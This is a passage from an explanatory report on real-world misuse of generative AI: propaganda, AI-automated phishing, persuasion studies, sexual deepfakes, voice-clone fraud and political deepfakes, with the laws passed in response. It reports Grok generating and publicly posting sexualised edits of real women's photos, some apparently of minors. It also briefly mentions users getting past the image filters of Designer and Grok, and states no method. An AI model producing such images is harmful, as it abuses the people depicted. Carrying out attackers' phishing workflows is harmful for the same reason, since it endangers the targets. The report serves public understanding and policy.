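He had a point about the board, whose readers had chosen to read this kind of material. But he had put racist abuse in front of people who didn't know they were part of a test, and had offered everyone else the means to repeat it elsewhere. GPT-4chan was also a real case of a danger that the Middlebury tests of GPT-2 had pointed to.

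Political operators have mostly used the technology for ordinary-looking comments. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts for a campaign against new data centres in the United States. In Malaysia, according to Anthropic, an Istanbul company used Claude to build a system that managed about a thousand fake X accounts. The system's users could set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views of the prime minister's account.

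### Spam and phishing

In 2024 Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested, on 101 volunteers, whether software could automate spear phishing, as Brundage and colleagues had predicted. Their program searched the internet for information about each person and used it to write a tailored email. Of the people who received these emails, 54 percent clicked on the link. The share was the same for emails written by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails. The sample was small, and clicking on a link is only the first step in a fraud, but the program did save labour.

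Criminals also use language models in everyday spam. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the security company Barracuda, estimated that models wrote 51 percent of the spam that Barracuda caught in April 2025. They estimated a share of 14 percent for emails in which a swindler poses as a manager or supplier to request a payment. They trained their detector on emails sent before ChatGPT appeared, assuming that people had written nearly all of them. The figures don't show how much more money the senders made by using the models. Text written by the models also lacks the spelling mistakes that once warned people about such emails.

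The most serious case in Anthropic's September report is a spying campaign by a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence. The group used Claude in almost every stage of its phishing, including choosing web addresses, sending the emails and checking which victims had fallen for them. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight. It tricked victims into authorising its device by signing in on a real login page.

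The harm here is concrete, and the victims can be counted. It's harder to tell how much of that harm the writing caused, because the group also used malicious software and tampered with hotel networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise found that attackers typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

### How far the operations reached

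OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-category system that the researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. An operation in Category One stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. In Category Four, the material has reached other media, such as radio, and in Category Five, politicians or celebrities have reacted to it. Category Six operations cause a policy change or a call to violence. The scale measures how far material spread, so even a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind.

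| Operation | Volume | Audience | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWeekly | Nearly 23,000 articles examined; output about doubled with AI | One false story reached members of Congress | Readers in a survey found AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as earlier ones |
| "Stop News", from Russia | 50 videos on YouTube and 56 on TikTok | About 255,000 YouTube views; 172 followers for the main X account | None |
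| LKM Company | At least 8,913 articles | Little sign of real readers | None |
| Iranian false journalists | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen outlets | None |
| Russian front in Latin America | Unknown | News media and politicians in several countries | Public comments by politicians; no measure of public opinion |

The figures for "Stop News" come from OpenAI (2025), which found no sign that other people had shared the videos or that news media had cited them. OpenAI also reported that the only replies to a China-linked campaign, "Nine-emdash Line", often came from accounts its operators controlled. It placed that campaign in Category Two and another, about technology and tariffs, in Category One.

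A fake Russian research institute did slightly better. Most of its social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Google wrote in February 2026 that groups from several countries were using its Gemini models to produce propaganda, but that this had not given their campaigns breakthrough capabilities.

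The operations with larger audiences usually had an established outlet. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. The company also found staff and contractors of Russian state media using Claude to write articles, captions and scripts for outlets that already had audiences.

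### What the persuasion experiments measured

Experiments can measure an effect on opinion, which the field reports almost never do. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) summarises one such experiment. The researchers took six real articles from covert propaganda campaigns, probably Russian or Iranian, and had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. They used three GPT-3 articles per topic so that the result would not depend on one unusually good output.

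Researchers tested real propaganda articles and GPT-3's versions of them on a sample of 8,221 Americans (Stanford HAI). About 24 percent of those who had read no article on a topic agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who had read the real propaganda and 44 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version. A campaign could therefore replace its writers with GPT-3 and lose very little persuasiveness, provided that it could get people to read the articles.

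Conversation proved more powerful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared current models with several kinds of human persuader. In most of the study, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

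Compared with the control group, ordinary people moved their partners by 4.7 points on average and elite debaters by 8.3. The models exceeded the debaters by 4.6 points. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for bonuses. Forty-three of them then trained with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they still fell 4.1 points short of the AI.

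The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Normally it replied at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would act, by letting each participant donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

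The first version of this paper appeared in June 2026, and that September the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. An effect of 1.9 points is still notable for one short conversation, but the decline suggests that a single encounter with a chatbot rarely changes a person's politics for long.

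For a campaign, the number of people who take part matters as much as the effect on each. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1 percent of a country's voters to talk to it for 14 minutes, and their views are still 1.9 points different months later. The average view of all voters then moves by

0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 points

on a scale of 100. In a country with 50 million voters, even this would take 500,000 conversations. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part, while the operators in the threat reports often struggled to get a single reply.

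The results on personalisation, which Brundage and colleagues had expected to matter, are less clear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better, with a 2025 study that found only small effects. In the 2025 study, filling a conversation with facts mattered more.

### Demand and distribution

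Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023, in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful and almost free, they wrote, yet most people saw few of them. The small group that consumed many did so because the stories suited their politics or their distrust of institutions, and this group already had more than it could read. The three also argued that more convincing fakes would have little added effect because crude ones already satisfied this demand, and that personalised messages would still have to reach the right people.

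Josh Goldstein, who led the GPT-3 experiment, told The Debrief that an oversaturation of online content might reduce the impact of propaganda. Benkler had said something similar about GPT-2 in 2019.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this argument about articles and posts. LKM Company's thousands of articles had few readers. OpenAI concluded from its October cases that planting stories in established media seemed to reach more people than running fake accounts, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

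The Russian operation in Latin America was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category Five, and AI-made fakes were a minority of its work. It ran a fake think tank whose local employees wrote most of its original material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. Its operators also said they had used letters to trick schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, a Polish report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

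But machine-written text can also help an operation find an audience. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write to editors, and a campaign that can send many good pitches will probably place more articles. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at Alethea, told Axios in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI was lowering the "cost of entry" enough for many more firms to offer influence operations for hire. More firms may mean attacks on local politicians whom nobody would have paid to smear before.

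The argument also applies less well to misuses that don't depend on readers' choices. A phishing email can work on someone who never wanted it, and an agency has to accept comments from the public. The argument doesn't easily fit conversation either. There were more than enough false articles long before 2023, but a skilled persuader with time to talk to each voter was always expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their fundraisers £140 an hour. AI removes most of that cost, though somebody still has to get the voter to start talking.

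Another objection is that the debate concentrates too much on deception. *Generative Propaganda* draws on interviews in India and Taiwan. The Indian influencers and political consultants used AI mainly to persuade, and often made its use obvious, partly to reduce their legal risk. A voter who knows that a song about a candidate is synthetic can still enjoy it and like the candidate more afterwards, an effect that counting false stories would miss.

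### The cases that investigators miss

Nearly all of these examples come from operations that somebody caught, and careless operators are easier to catch. DCWeekly's operators left instructions on their pages. The Russians in OpenAI's October report used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, which gave OpenAI an unusually full account of their work. Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher who had played down deepfakes in 2019, told KJZZ that the shortcut had "helped get them caught".

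These reports have other distortions. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable ones it found rather than typical misuse, which makes the average abuser look more capable than he is. It also sees operations while their material is still being prepared, and it shut some down before they could build an audience, so their low readership does not show how many people they would have reached. Both companies sell the models involved and have an interest in looking vigilant.

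The operators' own claims are no more reliable. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the Russians asked OpenAI's models to help them find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the operators' reports, and Anthropic had the same difficulty with the view counts on the Malaysian system's dashboard.

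The experiment on r/changemyview ran unnoticed for about four months on a forum with active moderators, who learned of it only when the researchers told them. AI companies can also miss influence operations, because each sees only what people do with its own models. If a group runs an open model on its own computers, edits the output and places it in real newspapers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have any record of it.

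## Sexual deepfakes after 2019

Sexual deepfakes became much easier to make after 2019, and the known victims increasingly included schoolgirls, colleagues and former partners. These deepfakes have had identifiable victims since the first clips appeared on Reddit in 2017, whereas investigators have struggled to show that machine-written propaganda changed many minds.

### One photograph instead of hundreds

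In June 2019 an anonymous programmer who called himself Alberto was selling DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Samantha Cole reported on it for Motherboard on 26 June. Alberto withdrew the program the next day, saying the world was not ready for it, but by then many people had copies. According to Ajder and colleagues, DeepNude's makers sold it to an anonymous buyer that July for $30,000.

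FakeApp had required hundreds of pictures of one woman and hours of computing, because each user had to train a network on her face. DeepNude's maker had already trained his network on photographs of many women, so his customers needed only one picture and less than a minute. The program generated a body to suit the pose rather than revealing the real one under the clothes. Cole found that it gave men female anatomy too, because it had been trained only on pictures of women.

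The older method was hard to use on women who had posted few photographs of themselves, but now a single staff portrait or yearbook picture was enough. According to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream*, apps that could "strip" any woman in a photograph were easily accessible within about a year of Cole's first reports.

In October 2020 Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, reported on a bot (an automated account) on the messaging service Telegram that, much like DeepNude, made fake nudes of women. By the end of that July, the bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of at least 104,852 women. In a poll on the bot's own channel, 63 percent of those who answered said they were interested in women they knew, and 16 percent in celebrities. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the result supports the suspicion that the company's 2019 count had missed most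 private women.

From 2022, image generators let users create a picture by describing it in words, or alter an existing picture to match a description. These models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, and if a model has learned a famous person's face, the user doesn't need a photograph of that person. As with GPT-3, a company that keeps a model's weights private can still refuse requests, in this case for sexual pictures of real people.

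### From Taylor Swift to the classroom

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. Journalists traced them to a Telegram group whose members had got past the filters on Designer, Microsoft's image generator, and the research company Graphika traced the pictures back to 4chan. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. X blocked searches for Swift's name for about two days, and Microsoft tightened its filters. Her fans posted concert footage to crowd out the pictures. The White House expressed alarm, and four senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue.

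In 2023, boys in a town in southern Spain made fake nudes of at least 20 local girls aged 11 to 17, and similar cases came to light in American high schools. One of the American victims, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of her. She later testified before Congress.

In August 2024 Ko Narin, a reporter at the South Korean newspaper Hankyoreh, uncovered Telegram groups that shared sexual deepfakes. Users, many of them teenagers, posted images of pupils, teachers and relatives, sometimes with the victim's phone number. One group reportedly had about 220,000 members, and a teachers' union estimated that the abuse had affected more than 200 schools. Police had recorded over 800 cases by the end of September, compared with 156 in all of 2021.

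The membership figure doesn't measure how many people made the images, and police totals also rise when publicity encourages victims to come forward. However, police had recorded 297 cases in the first seven months of the year, before the scandal, so publicity cannot explain the whole increase. On 26 September, South Korean lawmakers made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, punishable by up to three years in prison.

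The largest site for such videos was MrDeepFakes, which many former members of r/deepfakes had moved to in 2018. Its forum let customers order videos from other members. Catherine Han and colleagues found about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of some 3,800 people on the site in November 2023. It shut down on 4 May 2025, blaming a "critical service provider" that had stopped working with it. Three days later, CBC News, Bellingcat and two Danish news organisations identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind the site.

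It isn't clear why the provider withdrew. Sites devoted to deepfakes have no reputation to lose, but the case suggests they are vulnerable because they depend on ordinary companies that do. The bans of 2018 had not targeted this weakness. In September 2025, after the site had closed, an Australian court ordered one of its prolific users to pay A$343,500.

### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), brought this kind of abuse to X, a major social network. Users could ask it to alter a photograph a woman had posted, and it would publish the result beneath her post. Journalists reported cases in May 2025. The practice became a craze in late December, when users asked Grok to put women in bikinis or transparent clothes, or to add bruises.

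Reuters, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh and the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate all tried to measure it.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January 2026 | Public requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images by Grok | About 2 percent showed people who looked 18 or younger |
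| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images by Grok on X | About 6,700 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | A sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children |

If Reuters' ten minutes were typical, users made 612 such requests an hour, less than a tenth of Oh's figure. The two figures are compatible because Reuters counted one kind of request, while Oh counted several kinds of image a few days later. Three million images in 11 days is more than 11,000 an hour, but the Center counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear and did not check what the user had asked for. Some of the people pictured may have been invented, and others may have consented. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* refers to millions of non-consensual, sexually explicit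 images, which is more than this sample can support.

Euronews (2026) repeats the figure of 6,700 an hour and adds that dozens of those images involved children. Oh's analysis also found that Grok was producing 84 times as many such images as the five largest deepfake websites combined. The comparison is rough because people choose which pictures to upload to a website, whereas Grok posted its answers automatically. AI Forensics also examined about 800 pieces of content, again not a random sample, recovered from Grok's separate website and app, and found much more graphic material there.

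On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, though everyone could still make such pictures in other ways. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation that month, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for days or weeks. Euronews reported that by May X was blocking these edits in some countries, but users were still getting around the limits. In June, Wired found that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

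### What the counts measure

Surveys are the best way to estimate how many people are affected, because they can count people whose images never appeared on a public website. In 2024 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said they had been victims of synthetic intimate imagery. In a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, published by the child-protection organisation Thorn in 2025, about 6 percent said somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them. The two surveys used different questions and populations, so the results don't show whether the practice became more common. Both missed people who didn't know that such images of them existed, and perhaps some who were too embarrassed to answer.

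The most quoted figure for children comes from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in 2025. The estimate is based on surveys in 11 countries, so the world total must be higher.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better searching alone cannot explain so large an increase, but the charity counts videos, and several may show the same child or a child who does not exist. Its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025. Most came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in material it had collected for training AI.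 Because those images were real, a rise in the total is very weak evidence about deepfakes.

Legal 500 puts downloads of "nudify" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, at 483 million by April 2026, with revenue of more than $122 million. These figures do not measure the number of victims, because many people download an app and never use it, or use it on a picture of themselves.

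Adding up counts of downloads, images and victims would count the same person several times in different units. If a boy makes 40 fake pictures of one classmate and posts ten of them on each of two websites, the number of downloads rises by one. The number of images rises by 20 if a researcher searches both sites, and by 40 only if the police examine his phone. The number of victims rises by one, but a survey will miss her if she doesn't know about the pictures. Han's figures for MrDeepFakes give an average of about 11 videos per person.

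Percentages also get distorted as articles repeat them. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* says that 98 percent of AI pornography is made without consent. This looks like a misreading of a 2023 count by the company Security Hero, which found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Legal 500 says that 97 percent of all AI-created images are sexual images of women and girls, which cannot be right, given how many people use these generators for adverts, cartoons and pictures of pets. The claim that most victims are female is much better supported, since nearly every count that records the victims' sex has found it.

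### What it does to the victims

Most research on victims covers abuse involving intimate images of every kind, real or synthetic. In a 2021 study, Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand who had suffered such abuse. Many described their lives as divided into before and after the abuse. They were constantly afraid that the images would reappear, and some withdrew from friends and from the internet. The interviews are good evidence of what the harm can be like, but not of how common the worst effects are, because people who volunteer for such a study may have suffered more than others.

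There is less research on synthetic images alone, but individual accounts are similar. Rana Ayyub became more guarded online after the fake video of her in 2018, and MIT Technology Review mentions a poet and novelist whom deepfakes left frightened and ashamed. Public figures remain common targets. Entrevue cites a 2026 study by the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation that linked fifty European parliamentarians to pornographic deepfakes. Some women may leave politics or avoid it because of such attacks, though a list of targets doesn't show how many do.

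A criminal case from Ohio shows that sexual deepfakes can harm a victim even when she knows they are fake. In *The Rabbit Hole*, Peter Beck describes how James Strahler sent a woman he had dated sexual images of herself from unknown numbers while posing as a sympathetic friend. She could tell that some were fake because they looked glossy and the body wasn't like hers. But he also sent images to her mother, and a coworker later received some too. He demanded real nude pictures from other women by threatening to send the fakes to their families. In 2018 a member of r/deepfakes had argued that the technology was better in the hands of hobbyists than blackmailers, but Strahler needed no special skill to become a blackmailer.

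### The maker, the platform and the developer

The state laws of 2019 on sexual deepfakes dealt mainly with the person who shared an image. Later laws spread the responsibility more widely.

| Law | What it covers | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, offences, from May 2025 | Knowingly publishing an intimate fake of an identifiable person, or threatening to | The person who publishes or threatens |
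| US Take It Down Act, removal duty, from May 2026 | Failing to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | The platform |
| British offences, in stages from 2024 | Sharing an intimate fake without consent, or creating or requesting one | The person who shares, creates or requests it |
| EU ban, from 2 December 2026 | Supplying a system meant for intimate fakes or lacking reasonable safeguards, or using a system to make them | The supplier and the professional user |

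The American offence carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. For adults, it covers publication that was meant to cause harm or did cause it, so it closes the gap that Virginia's law left for people who claim they never meant to harass anyone. However, it covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real images. That requirement suits a law against deception better than one against sexual abuse. The Act also doesn't punish someone for making a fake of an adult and keeping it private.

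Strahler was probably the first person convicted under the Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 (WHIO), and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years (404 Media, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that term must come from the other charges, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, because the maximum sentence for the new offence is so short.

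By the summer, at least two other men had been charged. Prosecutors accuse one of posting fakes of politicians and actresses on a page with at least 2.1 million visits, and the other of publishing about 113 albums showing at least 50 victims, some of whom he knew. The authorities also seized two websites under the Act in June. Beck considers the law useful against such prolific offenders but is unsure how much it can do about a single picture made by a classmate or former boyfriend, which is less likely to attract federal investigators.

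For that victim, the removal duty may matter more. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, requires platforms to take down known identical copies as well as the reported image. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which invites complaints about platforms that have not acted after 48 hours. The victim no longer has to identify the maker or pay a lawyer, as she did under California's law of 2019. But she has to find the image first, and an altered copy may not count as identical. Civil liberties groups worried that platforms with only 48 hours to decide might delete lawful material too, to avoid trouble.

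The FTC has also warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools, and they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In the standard letter, the FTC treats each site as a platform that apparently failed to offer victims a way to request removal. This is an odd basis for acting against such a company, because a nudify site that promptly deleted images on request would meet the removal duty and could go on producing new ones.

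Britain has concentrated on the people who make and share the images. Since 2024, it has been an offence in England and Wales to share without consent an intimate image that shows or "appears to show" someone. A 2025 Act also made it an offence to create or request such an image, which covers a user who types a request into Grok and never shares the result. The government had not yet brought the new offence into force when the Grok craze began. In January 2026, it announced that it would do so within days and that it also planned to ban nudify apps.

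X took a similar view of responsibility. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and in July it sued a user whom police had arrested. The user is certainly responsible, but the company designed Grok, decided what it would refuse, and let it publish the pictures. The company also has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection for these pictures than for users' own posts, because its software produced them. Three teenagers from Tennessee are among those suing xAI.

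The EU ban goes furthest towards holding developers responsible. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include it. The Council and Parliament added it, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links their agreement to the outrage over Grok. According to Entrevue, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms.

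The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a supplier can break the rule by offering a system whose purpose is to make such images, or by offering a system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them. The first case covers DeepNude and its successors, while the second matters for a general product such as Grok. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* stresses that the ban doesn't cover every general-purpose model that somebody might misuse, so its reach depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. The Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines when the ban took effect.

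The ban may also miss much of what happened on X. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summarises it as covering depictions of a person's intimate parts and sexually explicit activities. A picture that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini may show neither, and would probably fall outside the American Act too. British law is somewhat broader and can cover images of people in underwear or transparent clothing. Canadian MPs debated the same problem in spring 2026. They voted to include "nearly nude" images in a criminal bill but rejected a wider proposal that mentioned transparent swimwear and bruises.

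Companies that break the EU ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*. On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps on their services. It's too early to know how well the ban works. Attack of the Fanboy reports doubts about whether national authorities have the powers they need. It also reports that the researcher Silvia Semenzin objects to victims having to prove they never consented, and wants whoever created or shared the image to have to prove consent instead.

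In the United States, rules on tools must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Unlike a law on publishing, which concerns one picture of one person, a law on software can affect all the lawful pictures people make with it. The European test of reasonable safeguards is one way to limit this effect, though it leaves developers less certain of what they must do.

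Rules on suppliers cannot remove software that people already have. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had used over 100 models, so losing any one of them would hardly have stopped him. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the EU ban to make such images harder to create and to push large companies towards better safeguards. But the AI Act's rules for users exclude purely personal activity, so the ban probably does not cover a schoolboy who runs a downloaded model at home, and national criminal law has to deal with him.

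## Fake voices and video in fraud and politics after 2019

Like programs for making fake nudes, voice-cloning programs soon needed far less material. Adobe had claimed that VoCo needed twenty minutes of recordings, but VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, needed three seconds. Many voicemail greetings are longer than that, and a company director who gives interviews may have hours of speech online.

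These programs need such a short sample because they have been trained on recordings of thousands of other speakers. In one common design, an encoder compresses the sample into a list of numbers that describes how the person sounds, and a second network turns typed words into speech in a matching voice. A fraudster who wants to hold a conversation can instead speak into voice conversion software, which keeps his words and timing but changes the voice. Other programs can replace a face during a video call.

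### The voice of the boss

These frauds are much older than voice cloning. Typically, a swindler finds out who handles payments at a company, poses as one of its directors, and tells an employee to pay for something urgent and secret. He moves the money abroad before anyone checks. Most such requests come by email, and a suspicious employee may want to hear the director's voice before paying. A cloned voice can remove that suspicion if the swindler makes the call, but it doesn't help him if the employee rings the director's usual number.

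In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like his superior at the German parent company, with the right accent and intonation. The caller told him to send about €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive paid. He refused a second payment because a promised refund had not arrived and the caller was using an Austrian number.

The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, relying on Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. Kirsch believed the criminals had used commercial software. He tried such a program on his own voice and found the result convincing. His test makes a cloned voice plausible, but nobody seems to have published a recording or forensic analysis, and a good human mimic could also have made the call.

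The evidence is better for the fraud against Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer, and suspected a trick. A video call with the officer and several colleagues, all of them fake, ended these doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million. Hong Kong police thought the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public videos, so the fake colleagues gave orders but did not really converse. Arup confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

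A simple question can expose even a good imitation. In July 2024 a caller who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive of Ferrari, asked one of the company's executives for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

Fraudsters have used the same trick on wealthy individuals. In February 2025, callers using a voice like that of Italy's defence minister asked rich Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. The businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million, which police later traced and froze.

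### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the most detailed official count. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 percent of all losses in the report. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The FBI has not yet published its count for 2026.

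| Type of fraud | AI-related losses in 2025 | All losses in 2025 | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |

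Frauds like the one against Arup fall under business email compromise, the FBI's term for tricking companies into sending payments. American companies reported only 135 such cases involving AI, and Arup alone lost almost as much as all of them combined. Most of the money lost to frauds involving AI went to investment frauds, where a fake celebrity video may attract victims and a chatbot may then keep thousands of conversations going.

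The figures do not separate cloned voices and faces from machine-written messages. The closest figure for voice cloning is the $5 million or more that people lost to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Some of these callers may not have used a clone, because a stranger crying on a bad line could fool a grandparent long before the software existed.

The figures also do not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. They depend on what victims noticed, and the FBI thinks many people never realise that AI played a part, which would make the total too low. But some victims may wrongly blame AI, and the total might include complaints about a worthless "AI trading program" even if nobody used AI to sell it.

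In employment fraud, the impostor is often the job applicant. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips do not quite match the voice, or the sound of a cough comes before the face moves. The impostor usually wants to get into the employer's computer network, so the reported losses may greatly understate the harm.

Impostors have tried the same methods on governments. In the summer of 2025, someone imitated the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to at least five people, including three foreign ministers. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

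### Surrender, vote-rigging and a robocall

Political fakes usually aim at a larger audience. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on the website of the channel Ukraine 24. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head was too big for the body and the voice was too deep. Zelensky was also an especially hard target, because Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that a fake surrender was likely and he could answer from his own well-known accounts.

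The Slovak case was closer to Chesney and Citron's scenario of a fake released just before an election. Two days before the parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the 48 hours before an election, which made it harder to respond. Facebook's rule on manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio.

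Progressive Slovakia came second, although two exit polls had put it first, and some commentators concluded that a deepfake had swung the election. The exit polls do not support this, because pollsters ask voters how they have just voted, and anyone who switched because of the recording would have reported their new choice. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, also thought the claim went beyond the evidence, and pointed out that Slovak politicians had been spreading falsehoods without AI for years.

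In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a fake of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary and save their vote for November. A New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired him, said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million under a law against faking caller ID, a tactic Jack Clark had raised with Congress in 2019. Kramer also faced criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

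A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. It imitated the look of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and included a synthetic version of one of its presenters.

| Fake | Known reach | Correction | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky video, 2022 | No reliable count | Zelensky replied the same day | No known surrender because of it |
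| Slovak recording, 2023 | No reliable count | Šimečka and Tódová denied it at once; fact-checkers found signs of AI | None measured; his party lost by about five points |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | An estimated 5,000 to 25,000 calls | The state's attorney general warned voters the next day | None measured; Biden won the primary |
| Connolly video, 2025 | About 30,000 views, according to press reports | Facebook removed it within hours | None measured; she won with 63 percent |

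The results of these elections are weak evidence of whether the fakes changed votes. Connolly was far ahead in the polls, so she could have lost some votes to the video without anyone noticing. The robocall, which asked people not to vote, would have worked only on those who believed it came from the president.

### The American midterms of 2026

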